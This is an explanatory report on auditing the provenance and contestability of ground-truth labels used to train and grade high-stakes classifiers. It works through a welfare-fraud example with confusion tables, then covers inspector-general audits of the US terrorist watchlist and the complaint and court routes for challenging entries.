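# Auditing the Provenance and Contestability of Ground-Truth Labels in High-Stakes AI Classifiers

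## What a ground-truth label is and how it can fail

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into categories, such as fraudulent and honest claims. Its builders usually give it past cases with the answers attached, rather than written sorting rules, and the program searches for patterns that reproduce those answers. Each answer is a *label*, and the labels that the builders treat as correct, whether or not they are, make up the *ground truth*. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, trace the phrase to remote sensing, where since the 1960s it has meant information gathered by measuring on the ground instead of interpreting an image taken from a distance.

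In security, policing, immigration and welfare, ground-truth labels are often official decisions. An agency lists somebody as a suspected terrorist, a police force records a teenager as a gang member, or a welfare office marks a claim as fraud, and a classifier later learns from those records. The officials may have been right, but the person they labelled often cannot see the evidence, and neither can the court, inspector or parliamentary committee that oversees the system. Auditing such labels means asking where they came from (their *provenance*) and whether the people they describe can challenge them (their *contestability*).

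### Training and scoring

Suppose a welfare office wants a program that picks out fraudulent claims. It collects several thousand old claims, each labeled "fraud" or "not fraud" by a caseworker. These labels are called *training labels*. The program tries a rule, counts how many labels the rule reproduces, then adjusts the rule and counts again until the count stops improving. Say the office records only one fact about each claim, the number of months since the claimant last reported income, and the program ends up with a rule that flags every claim where that number exceeds six.

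The office then tests the finished rule on ten claims it did not use in training. The labels on these claims are *reference labels*, because the office uses them only to grade the classifier's answers.

| Claim | Months since last income report | Reference label | Classifier's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | fraud | flag |
| B | 9 | fraud | flag |
| C | 11 | fraud | flag |
| D | 2 | fraud | no flag |
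| E | 8 | not fraud | flag |
| F | 12 | not fraud | flag |
| G | 1 | not fraud | no flag |
| H | 3 | not fraud | no flag |
| I | 5 | not fraud | no flag |
| J | 4 | not fraud | no flag |

Counting the combinations gives a *confusion table*:

| | Label: fraud | Label: not fraud | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the classifier flags, here 3 of 4, or 75%. *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, 4 of 6, or 67%. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, 3 of 5, or 60%. The *base rate* is the share of the population that truly has the property, 4 of 10, or 40%.

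Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If the same classifier, with the same sensitivity and specificity, screens 10,000 claims of which 100 are fraudulent, it flags 75 of the fraudulent claims and 3,300 of the 9,900 honest ones, so only about 2% of the flagged claims are fraudulent. Sensitivity can also be low. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites an outside evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system that many hospitals use. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%, while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients.

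These definitions refer to true cases, but the welfare office has only labels. Suppose the label on claim D is wrong because a caseworker attached another claimant's bank statements to the file. Then the classifier was right not to flag D. Its real sensitivity is 100% (3 of 3) and its real specificity is 71% (5 of 7), both higher than the office believes.

Suppose instead that D's label is right and A's is wrong. A's income report was lost in the post, and the caseworker labelled the case as fraud because there was no report on file. The classifier flags A for the same reason. Its true sensitivity is then 67%, its true specificity 57% and its true precision 40%, all lower than the office's figures. The office's confusion table is the same in both scenarios.

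According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, errors in the reference can raise or lower a test's measured accuracy, depending on whether the reference and the test tend to err in the same direction on the same patients. Shared errors are the more worrying kind here, because a classifier trained on an office's labels has probably learned some of the office's habits too.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reserves the terms "sensitivity" and "specificity" for comparisons with a reference standard, meaning the best available method of establishing who has a condition. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) works through a study of 220 people in which a new test is positive for 44 of the 51 who have the condition and negative for 168 of the 169 who do not, giving a sensitivity of 86.3% and a specificity of 99.4%. With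 a lesser benchmark, the calculations are the same, but the FDA wants the results called positive and negative percent *agreement*. High agreement does not prove that the new test is accurate, since both tests can be wrong. Poor agreement is also hard to interpret, because the new test may be worse or better than the benchmark and the FDA knows of no statistical method for telling which.

### Outcomes, expert judgements and designations

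How much this matters depends on where the labels come from. A lender can label an old loan "defaulted" because the payments stopped, which leaves records that do not depend on anyone's opinion of the borrower. The lender's ledger can show that the label is wrong, and so can the borrower's bank statements if the payments went to the wrong account.

Such labels still have gaps (a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid) and still depend on choices. Högberg and colleagues describe a catalogue of fresh impact craters on Mars in which a crater counted as fresh only if the archive held one image from before the impact and one from after. Some fresh craters were probably labelled "not fresh" because no spacecraft had photographed the spot in time.

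Other labels are an expert's judgement, such as a radiologist's reading of a mammogram. Later medical evidence can sometimes show whether the reading was right. *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* explains that breast screening usually checks positive readings by laboratory analysis of tissue and negative ones by two years of follow-up, because women whose scans look clear don't have tissue taken. These checks are useful because initial readings can be wrong. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, report that radiologists miss up to 12% of US breast cancers at the initial mammogram, and that fewer than half of the patients they recall for more imaging turn out to have cancer.

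Other readings have little to be checked against. Lebovitz and her co-authors spent 11 months in a large US hospital watching managers evaluate five AI tools, all of which had scored well against labels from qualified experts. None met expectations when the hospital tried it out. One tool estimated a child's skeletal age from an X-ray of the hand. Radiologists disagree with one another and with their own earlier readings on this task, and further tests add little certainty. The hospital used the average of two senior radiologists' opinions as its own ground truth for that tool. This is reasonable, but a score against that average measures how closely the tool agrees with those two radiologists.

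Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, put expert error into a formula. In their basic model, the label that annotator *i* gives to case *j* on occasion *t* is

Y_ijt = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

where μ_j is the true label, β_j is error that comes from the difficulty of the case, ρ_i is the annotator's standing tendency to err in some direction, and σ_ijt is whatever varies from one sitting to the next, such as fatigue. To estimate these terms separately, a researcher needs several people to label the same cases, and some of them to do it more than once. A hospital can arrange that. An authority that decides each case once, behind closed doors, produces no such data.

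Some labels are *designations*, which record an authority's decision rather than an observed outcome. An entry on the US terrorist watchlist is one example. It is hard to name a later event that could prove the entry wrong. If a person listed as a suspected terrorist lives peacefully for thirty years, that does not refute the suspicion, and the agency may even credit the listing for the peace. The entry shows only that the authority listed this person. Someone with the file and the authority's own standard can check whether the evidence met that standard, but there may be no way to check whether the person is dangerous, which is usually what the user of a classifier wants to know.

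### Four failures

Labels from all these sources go wrong in four main ways, and each calls for a different repair.

The record may be about the wrong person. In 2011 a car salesman in California told Sergio Ramirez that he was on "a terrorist list" (appeals-court opinion, in TransUnion, 2020). TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, had matched Ramirez's name to a similar one on a US Treasury list. The lawsuit that followed covered 8,185 people with such false alerts in their credit files (*Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled*, Los Angeles Times, 2021).

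The recorded facts may be wrong or stale. In 2004, an FBI agent put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian graduate student at Stanford, on the No Fly list by mistake. According to Just Security, the form asked agents to tick the lists on which a person should *not* appear.

The evidence for a label may fall short of the stated standard. A 1981 dataset that machine-learning researchers still use sorts mushrooms into "edible" and "poisonous". Högberg and colleagues point out that its makers labeled every mushroom of unknown edibility as poisonous. This is sensible caution for a cook, but those labels are not based on evidence that the mushrooms are poisonous.

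The standard may also not measure what the user thinks it measures. Arrests are easier to record than crimes, so builders of crime-prediction tools use arrest as a *proxy label*, a stand-in for what they want to predict. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) cites research that questions arrest as a proxy for offending because its validity differs by race. The paper also offers a statistical test of whether an algorithm predicts its intended target.

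Different people can notice each failure. Ramirez could tell at once that the alert described someone else. A person on a secret list generally cannot tell that the evidence was thin, because only someone with the file can. Checking individual records, however carefully, will not expose a bad proxy. Even if a database records every arrest accurately, and each arrest was of the right person and on good evidence, the label may still be a poor guide to who commits crimes.

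### Provenance and contestability

The provenance of a label is the record of who made it, when, by what standard, on what evidence, and what has changed since. This definition is stricter than the general one in the PROV standard for web data, which *The lifecycle of provenance metadata and its associated challenges and opportunities* (Missier, 2016) quotes: a record of the people, institutions and activities behind a piece of data. Provenance also covers more than what database engineers call lineage. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses "lineage" for the log of a data element's sources, transformations and destinations, and "provenance" for the broader question of who created the data, under what authority, and whether it deserves trust. A lineage log can show when one agency's computer copied an entry from another's without showing why the entry was made.

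Contestability is the practical ability of a labelled person to learn of the label, answer its basis and have it corrected. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) defines it more narrowly, as providing information that a person can use to demand that a decision be revoked. The information must show a serious possibility of error, which is enough to trigger a review but may not be enough to overturn the decision. The wider definition suits designations better, since information is of little use to someone who has nowhere to submit it. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) draws on reports of US states' automated decisions to show that contestability fails in practice when the state gives no notice of a decision, explains it inadequately or says too little about how to appeal.

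Good provenance does not make a label contestable. *VIDS* (2026), a standard for medical-image datasets, provides for a small file beside each label that records the annotator's identity and credentials, the software, the date, the time spent and the reviewer's verdict. That is better documentation than most police databases have, but it gives the patient no way to respond. In Ibrahim's case, a form showed exactly what had gone wrong, but she learned of it only through years of litigation, in which her requests for documents met "stubborn opposition at every turn", in the words of the court opinion on the U.S. Department of Justice website.

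A person can also contest a label without knowing how the error arose. Huang and Grote imagine that a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records show too much debt for her income, perhaps because of a clerical error or old data. They argue that the best remedy is for the bank to confirm the record with her directly. If she brings current statements and the bank reruns her application, she has contested the label successfully, even if nobody finds out who typed the wrong figure. This works because she has the evidence herself. If the figure had come from an informant's report that she could not read, she would have had no evidence to bring.

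An explanation alone does not let a person check a decision. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) describes a loan applicant who is told that she has too little credit history and too much debt. This satisfies the usual duty to explain, but she still cannot verify the data, test whether a change would have altered the result, or compare her treatment with that of similar applicants.

### The overseer's question

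An overseer may receive a confusion table and an assurance that the labels are sound, but no access to the files behind them. On the FDA's reasoning, she can conclude that the system agrees with the agency's labels to a certain extent, but she cannot yet call that agreement accuracy.

The FDA rejects re-examining only the cases where the classifier and the labels differ. In the welfare example, the agency would reopen claims D, E and F but not claim A, where the caseworker and the classifier made the same mistake. An unbiased estimate requires a sound reference standard and a re-examination of some cases where the classifier and the labels agree. The reference standard must also be independent of the classifier. If an office marks a claim as fraud partly because the classifier flagged it, that label is no longer a valid check on the classifier.

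Two demands follow, and later sections test real systems against them. Operators should know the error rates of both the labels and the classifier, and be able to say how they measured them. The person labelled should also have a real chance to contest the label. Huang and Grote similarly hold that developers and operators are responsible for showing that a system is reliable overall, while the person affected by a decision is responsible for showing that it is mistaken and needs usable information to do so.

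A system has to meet both demands. One that labels 95% of people correctly still mislabels the other 5%, and each of those people needs a way to show that their label is wrong. Even a fair complaints office hears only from people who have found out that they were labelled, so its files cannot be used to work out the error rate for everyone else.

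## The US terrorist watchlist: how entries are made and what audits found

Auditors have tested the US terrorist watchlist several times by comparing entries with the files behind them and with the government's own rules, although hardly any later event could disprove an entry. They found many mistakes, mostly in identifying details, paperwork and deadlines, but learned much less about whether the right people are on the list.

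### From case file to checkpoint

Until 2003, federal agencies kept at least a dozen separate watchlists. A presidential directive that September led to the Terrorist Screening Center, a multi-agency office under the FBI. The center merged the lists and has run the combined list since. It changed its name to the Threat Screening Center in March 2025.

*The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Terrorist Watchlist Nomination Practices* (2009), by the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, describes how the FBI nominated people to the watchlist in 2008. An agent who opened a terrorism investigation had ten working days to send a nomination form to a headquarters unit, or 24 hours if the subject belonged on the No Fly list, which bars people from boarding aircraft. The unit checked the form and forwarded it to the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC), where the government pools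 its intelligence on terrorism. NCTC staff entered the subject's details in a database called the Terrorist Identities Datamart Environment (TIDE). On weeknights TIDE sent its new entries to the Screening Center for a final check, and a nightly export then sent the updated list to the agencies that screen people.

FBI headquarters, NCTC and the Screening Center each had 24 hours to complete their step. A purely domestic case went straight from the FBI to the Screening Center, because TIDE is not allowed to hold information about purely domestic terrorism. To correct or remove an entry, the agent had to fill in the same form again.

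Watchlist nominations draw on information from intelligence agencies, US embassies and foreign governments as well as the FBI, according to *Terrorist Watchlist* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO describes the list as an unclassified dataset derived from a classified one. The list holds names, birth dates, photographs, fingerprints and iris scans. The evidence said to justify an entry, which the government calls *derogatory information*, stays in the classified database and the case files.

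A border officer, a visa official or a police officer at a traffic stop sees a possible match and some handling instructions, but not the reasons for the listing. Police receive an alert with advice to phone the Center and not to tell the person about the possible listing. The officer therefore cannot judge whether the label is sound, and the person may never learn about it.

### What it takes to list someone

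The usual standard for adding someone to the watchlist is *reasonable suspicion*. According to GAO, the nominating agency needs specific information that, taken with all the circumstances, creates a reasonable suspicion that the person is engaged, has engaged, or intends to engage in terrorism, or in preparing or aiding it. An agency can meet this standard and still nominate an innocent person.

Some entries are exempt from the ordinary test of evidence. The government's *March 2013 Watchlisting Guidance*, which The Intercept published, has a section on the biographic details required for these "exceptions to the minimum substantive derogatory standards". A question-and-answer report by GAO, also titled *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025), says people may be listed if they are known or suspected terrorists or are associated with them. GAO gives association as a ground for listing US persons (citizens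 and lawful permanent residents) too.

Two people can therefore have the same kind of entry for different reasons. One may have planned an attack, and the other may have a connection to someone who did. A classifier trained only on whether someone is listed cannot distinguish between them. GAO analysed data on the basis for entries that police encountered, so the Center records a basis for at least those entries. The FBI considered the results too sensitive for the public version of the 2026 report.

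FBI policy applied the label even more broadly. In 2009 the FBI required agents to nominate every subject of an international terrorism investigation, including preliminary investigations, which it opens to find out whether someone has links to terrorism. The man in Miami would have gone on the list before anyone knew whether he had such links. His entry would have been correct under the FBI's rules, but it would have shown only that the FBI had begun investigating him.

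### How many people are on it

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programs, counted about 1.1 million people on the list in August 2024. Fewer than 6,000 of them, about half of one percent, were US persons. The Center does not publish a figure. The Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Watchlist* cites media reports that the list included about 2 million people at the end of 2023.

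The 2 million figure might be a count of identities that somebody mistook for a count of people, though this is a guess. Older figures show how much the two counts can differ. The list contained more than 1.1 million identities at the end of 2008, but the Center had estimated that September that they belonged to about 400,000 people. The rest were aliases and other extra records.

If an auditor finds that 10% of records are wrong, the share of people with a wrong record could be higher or lower than 10%, depending on which people have duplicate records.

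### Wrong people and wrong details

The simplest mistake is to stop someone whose details only resemble those of a listed person. A follow-up audit published by the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General in 2007 reported on more than 99,000 calls that screeners had made to the Center since December 2003 about possible matches. The traveller or driver was the listed person in 53.4% of the calls and someone else in 43.4%. Center staff could not resolve the remaining 3.2% and passed them to the FBI.

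The matching had a precision of little more than half among cases that reached the call center. Agencies were screening about 270 million people a month at the time, so some false matches were inevitable, but roughly 43,000 calls were about the wrong person. Even a correct match establishes only the identity of a listed person, not whether the listing was justified.

The same audit then looked at the records themselves. The Inspector General's staff took 105 records that had been through the Center's routine quality checks and compared the identifying details across the Center's database, the agencies that had supplied them and the systems that screeners used. They also checked the handling instructions. In 38% of the records they found errors or inconsistencies that the Center had missed:

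- 35 records had identifying details that differed between databases.
- 7 had not reached every screening system that should have held them.
- 5 had the wrong handling instructions.

(These add up to more than 38% of 105 because some records had more than one fault.)

The 38% applies only to the records tested, not to the whole list, which held 689,613 records in March 2007. The Inspector General reports that the auditors chose records by judgement rather than at random. Center staff had already marked 51 of the records tested that year for problems such as missing, outdated or inaccurate information. The sample was therefore probably worse than the list as a whole, though by an unknown amount. The 38% still shows that the Center's routine checks missed many problems.

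One cause was that FBI analysts entered international suspects directly into a database that police use, and only then sent the form to NCTC. They often added details from the case file to the database that they never sent to NCTC. The auditors compared 25 domestic and 25 international nominations from the FBI. The domestic ones were generally accurate, but 16 of the international ones contained a total of 28 inconsistencies.

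This clerical problem is also a provenance problem. An analyst who found the man from Miami in both TIDE and the police database might think the second entry confirmed the first, even though both came from the same agent's form.

The watchlist also contained duplicate records. In 2005 the Inspector General found 31 cases in which several records shared the same five main identifying fields. By March 2007 there were 2,533 such cases, involving 6,262 records, and one set of details appeared 19 times. At least a fifth of the duplicate records differed in important ways, such as how to handle the person. One record described a man as "armed and dangerous with violent tendencies" and noted a warrant for his arrest, while another record for him mentioned neither.

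A police officer who saw only the second record could get hurt. Duplicates also make it harder to evaluate a classifier trained on such data. If one of a person's records is in the training set and another is in the test set, the test can overstate how well the classifier recognises new people.

Some of the Center's own reviewers read every document behind a record, while others relied on a summary. They worked alone after a few days of training, and their written procedures did not say which fields to compare. They also found problems faster than the agencies fixed them, so the backlog of unresolved problems raised since November 2006 grew from 177 that month to 2,514 in March 2007. By then the Center had improved provenance by adding a log to each record where staff could note their checks, but the auditors found that staff did not fill it in consistently.

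### Entries that outlived their reasons

In September 2006, Center staff noticed 2,682 records that the database was not sending to any screening system. Working with NCTC, they concluded that 2,118 should not have been on the watchlist at all. They reviewed the other 564 by hand and found eight that had been left out of the screening systems by mistake and needed a new nomination.

So 79% of these records did not belong on the list. That rate may not hold for the rest of the database, because staff noticed these records when something went wrong with them. No airport received the records, so they caused no one trouble there. But they stayed in the Center's database until the Center deleted them in April 2007, and any dataset drawn from it before then would have wrongly included 2,118 people as suspected terrorists.

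The Inspector General then examined the FBI's role. A March 2008 audit found that FBI field offices often submitted inaccurate or incomplete nominations and did not reliably update or remove entries. To find out how often these failures occurred, auditors for the 2009 report read the case files for 216 terrorism investigations at the FBI's offices in Los Angeles, Miami and Minneapolis.

| Test in the 2009 audit | Cases tested | Result |
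|---|---|---|
| Did the FBI nominate every subject it should have? | 216 investigations | 32 had at least one subject missing |
| Did the nomination go through on time? | 95 opened cases | 74 late, taking 42 days on average |
| Did the agent add newly found passport numbers and similar identifiers? | 12 cases that had any | 8 not updated |
| Did the FBI remove the subject on time after closing the case? | 85 closed cases | 61 removed late, after 60 days on average; 7 still listed against policy |

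The 67% often quoted for the third row represents only eight cases. The last row is based on more cases, and it shows that only 17 of the 85 closed cases ended as they should have. While the late removals were pending, screeners encountered nine of the former subjects 13 times. At least six of those encounters delayed travellers, including four US persons. Screeners also mistook at least one traveller for a former subject, so a stale entry can inconvenience someone who never had an entry.

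Some agents kept people listed because they thought they had to wait until headquarters approved closing the case. Others thought they should file the removal form at the same time as the request to close the case, and some did not treat removal as a priority. As far as the auditors could tell, the agents did not act out of malice.

In a separate test for the 2009 report, the auditors looked up the case type for all 68,669 watchlist identities that had come from the FBI, using a list the FBI gave them in February 2008. They found that 35% of the identities, almost 24,000, were attached to cases without a current terrorism classification, which is the most misleading number in the report. These cases had either an outdated terrorism code or a code for something other than terrorism.

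The 35 percent figure is the share of identities whose case files had outdated codes, which is different from the share listed in error. A person with an outdated code may still belong on the list, and FBI policy allowed some listings without an open terrorism investigation. The other 65 percent were checked only for a current code, so they would include anyone under a preliminary investigation that began with a worthless tip. The figure also counts identities instead of people and leaves out everything nominated by other agencies.

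The auditors read a sample of the oddly coded records and reported that many were for people whom the FBI had been right to list at first but should have removed after closing the case. One person stayed on the list for nearly five years after the case closed. The auditors gave no figure more precise than "many" in their summary, so the share of wrongful entries among the almost 24,000 is unknown, but it is fair to say that all of them needed review.

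### Entries with too little behind them

Few of these tests help show whether the evidence for listing a person was good enough, which is the question that matters most to that person. The best data on this question come from the Center's review of the No Fly list, which the 2007 audit describes.

In July 2006 a White House committee issued guidance on how to apply the No Fly criteria, and the Center reviewed all 71,872 No Fly records against it. By the end of January 2007 it had decided that 22,412 should move to the Selectee list, whose members can fly after extra screening, and that 5,086 should be on neither list. It concluded that the No Fly list should contain 34,230 records.

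These figures do not add up. Taking 22,412 and 5,086 away from 71,872 leaves 44,374, some 10,000 more than the Center's total. A footnote explains that agencies kept adding, changing and deleting No Fly records in the ordinary way while the review went on. It is therefore wrong to say that the review threw out half the list. What it did find is that 27,498 records, 38% of those it started with, did not belong on the No Fly list. (The match with the other 38% is a coincidence.)

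That is a large share, and it comes from the government's own reading of its rules. But the reviews were not fresh, independent decisions, because the reviewers worked for the agency that kept the list and knew that each person was already on it. Four out of five people they took off the No Fly list went onto the Selectee list, so the government still treated them as suspects. The Inspector General's staff later examined 15 of the reviewed records and found no mistakes, but they were checking whether the details matched across databases and whether the Center had carried out its own recommendations.

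The 2009 audit found that the FBI's Criminal Justice Information Services division sent names directly to NCTC, skipping a review that FBI policy required. Many of these nominations came with little or no explanation of why the person might have a connection to terrorism. The division also had no working process for updating or removing the resulting entries, so they could stay on the list indefinitely.

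Nobody knew how many such entries there were. The auditors estimated that about 62,000 nominations had bypassed the FBI's standard process, and that the FBI had nominated between 68,000 and 130,000 identities since 2003. An agency this unsure of how many labels it has issued is unlikely to know the grounds for each.

### People who were missing

The auditors worried at least as much about omissions. In the 2007 audit, they counted 20 records of known or suspected terrorists that had not reached the screeners who needed them, including the eight from the group of 564. In 2009, they found 35 people under investigation whom the FBI should have nominated but had not. One case had been open for almost four years. Many agents working on domestic terrorism did not know about the rule, and one agent said he had forgotten the paperwork.

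In at least three cases, people whose names matched those of subjects missing from the watchlist entered the United States. For the late nominations, the auditors found nine people with matching names who tried to cross a US border at least ten times before the watchlist entry went through. The auditors could not be sure that any of these people were the subjects themselves, a problem the Center also faces when it matches names.

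If somebody had used the list to grade a classifier, flagging one of those 35 would have counted as a false alarm.

Because the audits relied on FBI files, they could find missing entries only among people the FBI was already investigating. They could not estimate how many dangerous people the FBI had never heard of.

It is also hard to reduce wrongful omissions and wrongful listings at the same time. The FBI could avoid omissions by nominating every subject as soon as it opens a case, and its policy on international cases came close to that. But including more cases with weak grounds puts more innocent people on the list, and they stay there if agents are slow to fill in removal forms.

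### What a correct entry would establish

Almost all of these tests compared one record with another or with a rule about paperwork. In 2007, however, the auditors also checked records against the criteria for particular watchlists, to see whether each person was on the appropriate one. None of the published results measures how many listed people were dangerous.

An entry can pass nearly every test described so far and still label an innocent man as a suspected terrorist. Suppose the case against the man in Miami began with a lie from a business rival. The agent files the form on the third day, the man's name and passport number match in every database, and he has the right handling instruction. When the case collapses a year later, the agent removes him within a week, but he has been wrongly labelled for that whole year. The entry for a real bomb-maker with one wrong digit in his passport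 number, however, would count among the 38% with errors.

The error rates in these audits do not show how many listed people are innocent or dangerous. The inconsistencies still matter because they lead to mistaken stops and missed suspects. Even with perfect records, a classifier trained on the list would learn to predict whom agencies nominate, which is only a proxy for who would commit an attack.

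### Police stops and outside oversight

The Inspector General's figures are old, and the government has since changed its procedures. The latest interagency guidance on watchlisting, for example, dates from 2023. Recent public audits contain less about the accuracy of entries. GAO's January 2026 report covers what state and local police do when an alert comes up.

Between fiscal years 2019 and 2024, 2,198 state, local and tribal police agencies reported encounters that the Center confirmed as matches, and these made up about 5% of all confirmed matches. GAO held 26 interviews with officials from 55 such agencies, mostly in California, Michigan, Texas and Virginia. In 12 interviews, officials said their officers did not always call the Center when they should, while in nine they believed officers did. Some said the alert can be hard to spot among other information on the screen. In half of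 the interviews, officials thought some of their officers were not ready to handle such a stop. GAO notes that the interviews do not represent police nationwide, but they show that the Center cannot assume it is told about every match.

A unit at the Center used to sample the alerts that police had received, compare them with the calls that came in, and contact departments that had not called. The unit stopped work about five years before the report, partly for lack of resources, and officials could find no documents on how it had operated.

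Officers who decide that a driver is not the listed person may skip the call to the Center. The Center accepts this because a call for every alert would overwhelm its staff, but its statistics therefore leave out many of the easiest mismatches. In the 2007 audit, 43.4% of calls were about the wrong person. The share of alerts about the wrong person may have been higher, and nobody can now calculate by how much. This is a small example of selective labels, where an answer exists only for the cases that someone chose to follow up.

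The driver is also at risk. GAO warns that officers who do not understand the list may overreact, for instance by wrongly arresting someone. The FBI sets minimum requirements for state training on the police database, but these do not cover the watchlist, and officials in 16 of the 26 interviews had received no training on it or knew of none currently available. The FBI agreed to find out how consistently police report encounters, plan its outreach and review what states teach.

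The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had reviewed the list more broadly a year earlier. Its report, published on January 23, 2025, gave new information about the list and recommended several improvements. *Oversight Board's Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul*, published by Just Security, argued that the findings justified going well beyond those recommendations. Within weeks, the Trump administration had dismissed all three of the Board's Democratic members, as Hendrix (2025) noted in *Watching the Watchers*. That left the Board with one member, two short of a quorum.

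## Challenging a watchlist entry: complaints and court cases

People who suspect they are on the watchlist can prompt a check of their entries by complaining to the government or suing it. Between December 2021 and September 2023, the government removed or downgraded 36% of the listed US persons who complained. Lawsuits have exposed one outright mistake and won some travellers the right to know that they are on the No Fly list, but no ruling has established how often the suspicions behind the entries are correct.

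### What complainants find out

In 2019, an airline refused to let Saad bin Khalid, a US citizen of Pakistani descent, board a flight from Pakistan to the United States. He complained to the Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (TRIP), which the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) runs for the Department of Homeland Security. TRIP has extra stages for US persons on the No Fly list. Khalid went through all of them, according to *Saad Bin Khalid v. Transportation Security Administration* (2026), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

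TSA first checks with the Threat Screening Center whether the traveller is on the No Fly list or was stopped for some other reason, such as resembling someone who is. TRIP told Khalid that he was on the list, and he asked for more information. In January 2022, he received a letter stating the criterion the government had applied, that he posed a threat of committing a violent act of terrorism and was "operationally capable" of doing so. The letter also summarised the FBI's unclassified reasons. The government had concerns about his association with a known terrorist organisation and about his candour in a 2012 FBI interview about his contacts and activities in Pakistan.

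Khalid's lawyer replied that his client had been a minor at the time of the interview, had told the truth as he remembered it, and had no association with foreign terrorists. The Center could have taken him off the list at this point, but it recommended keeping him on. TSA's Administrator, who had the final decision, followed the recommendation in June 2022.

Some people learn much less. In *Kashem v. Barr* (Ninth Circuit, 2019), the government gave one man a one-sentence explanation that cited "concerns" about the nature and purpose of a 2010 trip to Yemen. It gave the judges a fuller account in a classified filing that he could not read.

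Even a short explanation of a listing can help a person challenge it if it refers to something they can document. The D.C. Circuit mentions another man, Tarhuni, whom the government had listed over his travel to Libya. He sent a detailed description of what he had done there, and the government removed him, citing his submissions among its reasons. It is hard to think of a document that would prove Khalid incapable of terrorism in the way that tickets and hotel bills can support an account of a trip.

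Most complainants never reach these stages:

| | Most complainants | US persons who could not board because they are on the No Fly list |
|---|---|---|
| Does TRIP confirm the listing? | No | Yes |
| Does TRIP give reasons? | No | It gives the criterion and sometimes an unclassified summary |
| Who decides? | The Threat Screening Center | TSA's Administrator, after a recommendation from the Center |
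| What stays secret? | The listing and all the evidence | Classified and other sensitive evidence |

The government usually closes a complaint with a letter saying that it has made any corrections it found necessary. A judge in the Northern District of Texas (2023) called this "cryptic" and pointed out that passengers cannot work out their status from extra screening either, because many people get it for reasons unrelated to the watchlist. Freedom-of-information requests seldom help. According to GAO, agencies may respond that they can neither confirm nor deny that the records exist.

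The government says it has this policy because confirming a listing could reveal how investigators identified someone. A real suspect could then change their behaviour, avoid detection or destroy evidence. To work, the policy also has to cover people who are not listed, because if TRIP cleared all of them, anyone who got a vaguer letter would know they were listed.

This argument is weaker for the No Fly list, since anyone an airline has turned away already has good reason to suspect they are on it. The government has confirmed No Fly status to US persons since 2015. Confirming an entry on the wider watchlist could tell a suspect something new, but it would also give an innocent person their first real chance to object. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board did not resolve the dispute over redress in its January 2025 report, and its members split over recommendation 7.

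### What complaints reveal about errors

US persons sent TRIP roughly 20,000 inquiries between December 7, 2021 and September 30, 2023. GAO found that only 289 of them, about 1.5%, came from people who were on the watchlist or whom screeners had mistaken for someone on it.

| Outcome | Inquiries |
|---|---|
| No change to the person's status | 171 |
| Removed from the watchlist | 88 |
| Moved to a less restrictive part of the watchlist | 9 |
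| Mistaken identity, never listed | 21 |
| Total | 289 |

Excluding the 21 cases of mistaken identity, 268 complainants were actually listed. The government changed the status of 97 of them, or 36%.

Some of the 36% may have met the standard when they were first entered. The government removes people when it discovers that its derogatory information was false, but also when circumstances change, for example when somebody cuts ties with a suspected terrorist. GAO's public figures do not separate these reasons, so an auditor would need the reason for each removal to know whether the label had been wrong from the start or had become outdated.

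The 171 unchanged entries are not proven correct either, because the Center reviewed its own list, usually without telling complainants the case against them. A *re-adjudication*, meaning a fresh decision by reviewers who do not know the first one, would be better evidence.

The complainants are also a small and unusual part of the list. Suppose the list held exactly 6,000 US persons during GAO's period, close to the Oversight Board's later count, including the 268 who complained. If the government had left all the non-complainants' entries unchanged, a review of the whole group would have changed 97 entries, or 1.6%. If it had changed all the non-complainants' entries, the figure would be 97%. The complaint data are compatible with any figure in between.

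Guessing how complainants differ from other people on the list does not reduce this uncertainty much. Innocent people may be more willing to draw the government's attention, which would make the complaint figures look worse than the list as a whole. But someone listed on very weak evidence may never find out, particularly if they rarely fly. Frequent travelers have more chances to notice a problem, whether or not they are dangerous.

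In 2007, the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General found an even higher rate of changes. The Center had closed 388 complaints since January 2005 and concluded that 45% of the watchlist records in those complaints needed to be modified or deleted. But a modification could mean adding a missing detail to a justified entry. The Center also noted that some changes may have coincided with routine updates, so the complaints did not necessarily cause them.

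The auditors read 20 complaint files and found that the Center had followed its procedures and resolved each case appropriately. The Center's reviews took 67 days on average. The auditors also suggested that the Center review the entries of people whom screeners encountered often, instead of waiting for them to complain. That would help some people who do not know they are listed, but it would miss those who seldom meet a screener.

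In 2022, only 9 of 370 complainants (2.4%) were on the list, which sounds far more reassuring. This count must cover a narrower group than GAO's 20,000 inquiries. Like GAO's figure, it measures how many complainants were listed, not how many listings were wrong, so anywhere from none to all nine of the entries could have been mistaken.

### How courts forced the government to disclose No Fly status

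Rahinah Ibrahim's case is the clearest example of a court finding that a label was false. In January 2005, police at San Francisco airport handcuffed Ibrahim, who was using a wheelchair, and held her for about two hours. She flew home to Malaysia the next day, and the US government then revoked her student visa. She sued in 2006. The FBI agent who had filled in her watchlist form contrary to its instructions learned of his mistake only when her lawyers questioned him in 2013.

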